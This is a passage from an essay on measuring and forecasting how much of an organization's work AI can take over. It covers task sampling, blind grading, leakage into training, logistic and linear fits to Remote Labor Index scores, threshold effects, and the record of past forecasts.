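The usual 95% interval runs from about 18% to 36% with equal groups, and from about 12% to 42% with groups in proportion to ticket count. With proportional groups, there is also a 29% chance that the AI fails all nine 40-hour tickets in the sample. The team would then conclude that AI can't do any of its largest jobs, which make up more than 60% of the team's hours.

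Equal groups are more precise for the same number of tasks but take longer to grade. In 71 hours, the team could grade about 220 tasks sampled in proportion to ticket count, and the standard error would be 4.8 points, almost the same as with equal groups. The team should therefore favor large tickets if preparing snapshots is the main constraint. If graders' time is the main constraint, the choice makes little difference.

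Dividing each size group by testability as well, in the right proportions, would lower the standard error only from 4.7 to 4.4 points. The sample has to include fuzzy tickets mainly because leaving them out would bias the result.

Lost tasks can distort the estimate more than an unlucky draw. Suppose the team can't recreate the starting point for five of the 30 largest tickets. Counting all five as failures and then as successes gives two estimates about ten points apart, and the team should report both. The 6,400 hours also cover only ticketed work. If team members spent another 1,600 hours on unlogged work that AI couldn't do, the 27% would fall to 22%.

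### Privacy, leakage and blind grading

A snapshot that preserves a worker's context may include customers' details and messages from colleagues who never agreed to take part. Microsoft could publish its figures about meetings because it had combined and anonymized the data, and it left out customers in education and the European Union. An organization can't combine its tasks like this, because the agent needs the actual email thread. The organization can instead replace each person's name with an invented one and use it consistently, which keeps the thread readable. Deleting whole passages is riskier, since they may contain information the worker needed.

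Some files will be too sensitive to use. The organization should decide which kinds to exclude before the draw and record how many hours of work they account for. If staff could withdraw tasks afterwards, nobody would know whether they were protecting a client or hiding a job that had gone badly. Staff also need to trust that managers won't judge them by the recorded hours, or they will log the hours they think managers want to see.

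Tasks can also leak into the training of future models, because each attempt by an agent includes the files it needed. An organization can require a contract forbidding its AI supplier to train on its data, and can keep the human solutions and judging conditions on its own computers. Replacing the tasks regularly, as Jha and colleagues do with Harvest, gives more protection, because a model can't have trained on work done after its training ended.

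Outsiders can't check results on secret tasks, but a NIST program that began in July offers a compromise. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers and experts can give NIST their own test data, and NIST runs leading models on it, keeps it hidden from developers, and reports how the models compare. A hospital or law firm would still have to be willing to send its files to a government agency.

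Leakage can happen inside the organization too. If engineers improve their agent's instructions by studying the tasks it failed, its score on those tasks will rise faster than its ability on other work. They should set aside some tasks that nobody uses to improve the agent.

A person who has just done a job can grade the AI's version in a few minutes, but they can't grade it blind because they recognize their own work. They may reject a good solution because it differs from theirs, or be too generous because they have wanted to get rid of that kind of job for years. A colleague could judge both versions without knowing which is which, but would need much longer, which uses more of the grading budget.

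A sensible compromise is to have the person who did the job grade every task, and a colleague grade a random third of them blind. The human and AI versions should be in the same format, with obvious signs of their origin removed. If the colleagues accept noticeably more or less of the AI's work on those tasks than the original workers do, the organization can adjust the other grades by the difference. The colleagues will also reject some of the human work, and that rejection rate provides a human baseline without extra grading.

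## Turning repeated task samples into a forecast

The invented team in the previous section found that AI could take over about 27% of its working hours. To forecast when that share will reach 50%, the team has to repeat the measurement with newer models, fit a curve to the results, and assume how its work will change in the meantime.

The team will measure change more precisely if it gives every model the same tasks. Suppose one model completes 27 of 100 tasks of equal length, and a year later a newer model completes 37 of a fresh 100. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from −3 to 23 points, because the new tasks may happen to be easier. If both models attempt the same 100 tasks, and the newer one completes 12 that the older one failed but fails two that the older one completed, the interval narrows to 3 to 17 points.

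The tools, budget and graders also have to stay the same. If the team changes any of them, it should rerun an older model under the new conditions to measure the effect.

### Two curves through the Remote Labor Index

The best score on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects, rose from 2.5% at the end of October 2025 to 15.8% about eight months later, according to an update from the Center for AI Safety. That is an average of 1.66 points a month. If the score kept rising at that rate, it would reach 50% after another 20.6 months, in March 2028.

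A straight line eventually passes 100%, so forecasters often prefer a logistic curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. It treats the odds of success (successes divided by failures) as growing by a constant factor each month:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·t

Here p is the score and t is the number of months since the July update. The July score gives a = ln(0.158 / 0.842) = −1.67. The same expression for 2.5% is −3.66, so b = (3.66 − 1.67) / 8, or about 0.249. At a score of 50%, the left side is zero, so t = 1.67 / 0.249, or 6.7 months. The curve reaches 50% in late January 2027, 14 months before the straight line.

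Each curve has two adjustable numbers, so both can fit any two scores exactly. The October and July scores therefore can't show which curve is better, though later scores could in principle.

| Date | Straight line | Logistic curve | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2026 | 22% | 34% | 21.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| November 9, 2026 | 23% | 35% | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

A forecaster choosing at the end of October would have picked the straight line. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which completed 41.3% of the projects (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*), and the logistic curve proved closer than the line. A constant-doubling curve would have been closest, at 43%. But Hinchcliffe (2026) warns in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that the index's three-month doubling may not be safe to project to 2030, because the score has an upper limit. Two more doublings from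 41.3% would put it at 165%, above the maximum of 100%.

The table shows three curves that all pass through 2.5% and 41.3%. The new score brings their dates for reaching 50% much closer together, but the curves still diverge afterward.

| Curve | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | February 2027 | February 2028 |
| Logistic, leveling off at 100% | December 2026 | August 2027 |
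| Logistic, leveling off at 68% | January 2027 | Never |

The 68% in the last row is the share of previously merged human code that maintainers accepted in METR's study. If graders would reject a similar share of a second freelancer's work, an AI as good as that freelancer would also level off near 68%, though a better AI could score higher. We can't tell from scores below 50% where AI will level off, so a forecaster should be more confident about when AI will succeed on half of these projects than about when it will succeed on nearly all of them.

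The change in test conditions also adds uncertainty, because the July agents had more time, bigger budgets, better tools and a second agent to check their work. If the best agent of October 2025 would have scored 6% under those conditions instead of 2.5%, extrapolating from 6% to 15.8% moves the projected date for reaching 50% from January to July 2027 on the logistic curve and from March to October 2028 on the straight line. Running one older model in the new setup would have shown the size of this effect. At the usual limit of $50 per project, it would have cost at most $12,000 in model fees, plus the graders' time.

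Even a constant budget doesn't keep conditions the same. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), while Fable 5.1 cost $50, so the same budget buys 25% more output from the newer model.

### Average scores and the acceptance line

The Remote Labor Index also has a measure that rose before the automation rate did. Graders compare two AI deliverables for the same project and decide which is closer to completing it and which is better overall. Scale Labs turns these comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their results against one another. Newer models consistently rated higher than older ones, even while almost none of their work was good enough for a client.

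If AI's work on many tasks falls short of the acceptance standard by a similar amount, AI can improve for a long time without automating any tasks and then automate many at once.

In an invented example, a team has 100 tasks of equal length and accepts only work that scores at least 90 out of 100. Each new generation of AI scores ten points higher on every task, up to the maximum of 100.

| Generation | 10 routine tasks | 70 ordinary tasks | 20 hard tasks | Average score | Accepted |
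|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 65 | 30 | 59 | 0% |
| 2 | 85 | 75 | 40 | 69 | 0% |
| 3 | 95 | 85 | 50 | 79 | 10% |
| 4 | 100 | 95 | 60 | 88.5 | 80% |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 94 | 80% |

Somebody who followed only the acceptance rate would see no progress, then a jump of 70 points, then no progress again. The average alone would show a steady rise, with no warning of the jump. If the scores had been spread evenly from 0 to 100, the same improvement would have raised the acceptance rate by about ten points each time.

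Long lists of requirements can produce the same pattern. Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements, and the AI has the same independent chance of meeting each. With a 65% chance, it will almost never meet all 20. With 90% it will do so 12% of the time, with 95% about 36%, and with 99% about 82%. In practice, an AI that misunderstands a request fails several requirements together, so complete successes come somewhat earlier than this calculation implies. But the calculation helps explain how the leading models averaged 65% on Epoch AI's rubrics in October without producing any work that Epoch would accept.

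The threshold effect could also explain Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that the model scored much higher than Opus 5.5 on the index but only slightly higher on some other benchmarks, such as FrontierCode 2.0 (49.1% against 45.5%). He concludes from the index that Fable 5.2 can do tasks that were previously impossible. He may be right, but Opus 5.5 may also have come close on many of the same projects, so that a modest improvement was enough to get them accepted. Testing this would require examining how far Opus 5.5's rejected work was from acceptable.

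An organization can collect this information for its own tasks by having graders estimate how long each rejected piece of work would take to make usable. The next model could raise A(t) sharply if the work behind half of the rejected hours needs only minor repairs, but a jump is less likely if most of the rejected work would have to be started again. A(t) also depends on the standard for accepting work. In the MIT study by Mertens and colleagues, about one AI answer in ten met the minimum standard but was worse than an average worker's, so a small change in what a manager will accept would change the result for those answers.

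### When the work itself changes

When AI takes over a task, people usually stop doing it and spend the time on something else. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether to keep testing AI on the original tasks or draw a new sample from people's current work.

Suppose a team's job takes 100 hours a week. In the first year AI can do 30 of those hours, so the team hands them over and takes on 30 hours of new work, such as supervising the AI and visiting more customers. In the second year AI can do 50 of the original 100 hours. The team's current job consists of the 70 original hours it kept, of which AI can now do 20, and the 30 new hours, of which it can do 5.

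| Sample | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (the original 100 hours) | 30% | 50% |
| Refreshed (the hours people work now) | 30% | 25% |

A manager who assumes the fixed sample describes the current job might expect AI to take over half of it, when the true share is a quarter. One who has only the refreshed sample might think AI had got worse, although it can do 25 hours of work that it couldn't do a year earlier. Epoch's results changed in a similar way when it dropped its basic chart-making task, because that removed a success.

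Statistical agencies have the same problem when they measure inflation. A price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods. If an agency never updated the basket, it would still be pricing goods that few people buy, such as typewriters. If it compared the cost of a different basket each year, it couldn't separate higher prices from changes in what people buy. So agencies update the basket from time to time and price the old and new baskets in the same period, which lets them join the two series.

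Forecasters of automation could keep the original sample of tasks for as long as it stays secret, draw a new one every year, and report results on both. The fixed sample measures how far AI has come on the work of a particular year, and the refreshed sample measures how much of today's job it could take over. Whenever forecasters draw a new sample, they should test the same models on it and the previous one. Otherwise a change in the tasks could look like a change in the models, as it would if someone joined the scores from the two versions of FrontierCode into one series.

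Neither sample alone gives the date when AI will be able to do a whole job. The date depends on whether AI learns to do new work faster than people find it. Import AI similarly describes the rise of the Remote Labor Index as AI's expanding capability against people's expanding comparative advantage, meaning the work at which they remain relatively better. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho argued that people may be able to keep moving to new work for surprisingly long, a strong opinion he said he held loosely. One reason he gave was Moravec's paradox, that AI is often good at what people find hard and bad at what they find easy, which makes it difficult to guess what work will remain. A refreshed sample would test his view, because its score would stay low if he is right and approach 100% if people run out of new work.

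### Benchmark trends and real samples

Most organizations have no series of this kind, and it would take them years to build one. Benchmarks already have years of data, with METR's time horizons going back to models from 2019. Any developer's model can attempt the same tasks, and a program can score most of them cheaply. METR has also found fairly similar growth rates across several kinds of digital work, even where the horizons differed widely.

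A benchmark can also last longer if its builder can make the tasks harder without changing their form. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI designed MirrorCode for this purpose. The AI gets an existing program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and has to write a program that behaves identically. The tasks range from tiny utilities to programs of roughly 100,000 lines. AI could already reproduce one program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. The models were better than he had expected, and could do many of the early tasks before he released the benchmark.

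MirrorCode's tasks specify exactly what to build, which managers rarely do. Benchmarks also cover few kinds of work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the O\*NET database, and they covered 924 of its 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. In computing and mathematics, 29 of 36 occupations had at least one task with five or more test questions, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells data and tests to AI developers, so it gains if people think more benchmarks are needed, but the imbalance between fields is too large for that incentive to explain.

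Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models for a benchmark, much as a school might teach students to pass the SAT. The benchmark score can then rise faster than the ability a forecaster cares about. Samples of real tasks avoid much of this problem because outsiders don't have the tasks, and the results are closer to what is being forecast. But these samples cover short periods and are noisy. Epoch's two rounds were less than a month apart, and its 11 tasks came from one small organization.

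A real task sample and a benchmark can make up for each other's weaknesses. A forecaster would give the sample to several models, including old ones, and fit a curve relating each model's benchmark score to its acceptance rate. The forecaster can then extrapolate the benchmark scores, which have a long history, and use the curve to convert the result into an acceptance rate.

A forecast based on too few models can be badly wrong. Before Fable 5.2 came out, Fable 5.1 had scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, and GPT-6 Astra had scored 169 and 20.8%. If each point on Epoch's index raises the log-odds of completing a project by the same amount, these scores imply that a model scoring 174 should complete about 26% of the freelance projects. Fable 5.2 scored 174 and completed 41.3%. Epoch had changed how it calculates its index in the meantime, but the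 larger problem is that two models only three points apart can't reliably determine the slope of the curve, so a forecaster needs models whose scores differ much more.

Even a good calibration can stop working. This happened when the Center for AI Safety used its automated judge on newer models, although the judge's ranking of the models still agreed closely with the human ranking (rank correlation 0.90). A benchmark may similarly remain useful for ranking models after its relationship to real work has changed, so each new generation of models should attempt at least part of the real sample.

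Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, has suggested testing whether progress on one kind of work carries over to another. Researchers could keep two benchmarks secret, one of dull temporary office work and one of video games, and see whether scores on both rise at the same time. If so, a forecaster would have more reason to apply a trend from one kind of task to the rest. He warned that a developer might happen to have bought training material that resembled one of the secret tests.

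### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have often underestimated AI benchmark scores. In an AI Digest survey about progress in 2025, forecasters significantly underestimated how well AI would do on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's time horizons grew faster than Ho expected this year, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that Fable 5.2's index score was above the earlier trend.

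Forecasts of AI's practical effects have more often been too high than too low. Developers in METR's early 2025 experiment expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. Businesses told the Census Bureau in 2023 that AI use would grow about twice as fast as it did. Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would solve problems like those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, he would have predicted much larger economic and social effects than AI had when it scored around 50%. Burnham thought people had expected too much from benchmarks, but also that the heavy investment in AI since then showed the progress was important.

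These are only a few cases, and none was a forecast of A(t). But they suggest that converting a benchmark trend into a date for automation could introduce two errors in opposite directions, which could cancel and make the forecast look accurate. Forecasters should therefore record separate predictions for the benchmark and the real sample, along with the tasks, the standard for acceptance, the tools and the date.

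Judging a forecaster takes many predictions. Ho gave AI chances of 10%, 5% and 10% of succeeding at his three tasks by the end of 2026. If those probabilities were right and the outcomes independent, AI would still have a 23% chance of succeeding on at least one, so a single success would not show that he was wrong.

Before a new model comes out, staff at an organization with a sample of 90 tasks could estimate the chance that they would accept its work on each one. If they put 30 tasks at 10%, 30 at 40% and 30 at 80%, they should expect to accept about 3, 12 and 24 outputs. Suppose they accept 2, 20 and 25. Their estimates were about right for the hardest and easiest tasks but too low for the middle group, so they can raise their estimates for tasks like the ones in that group before the next model arrives.
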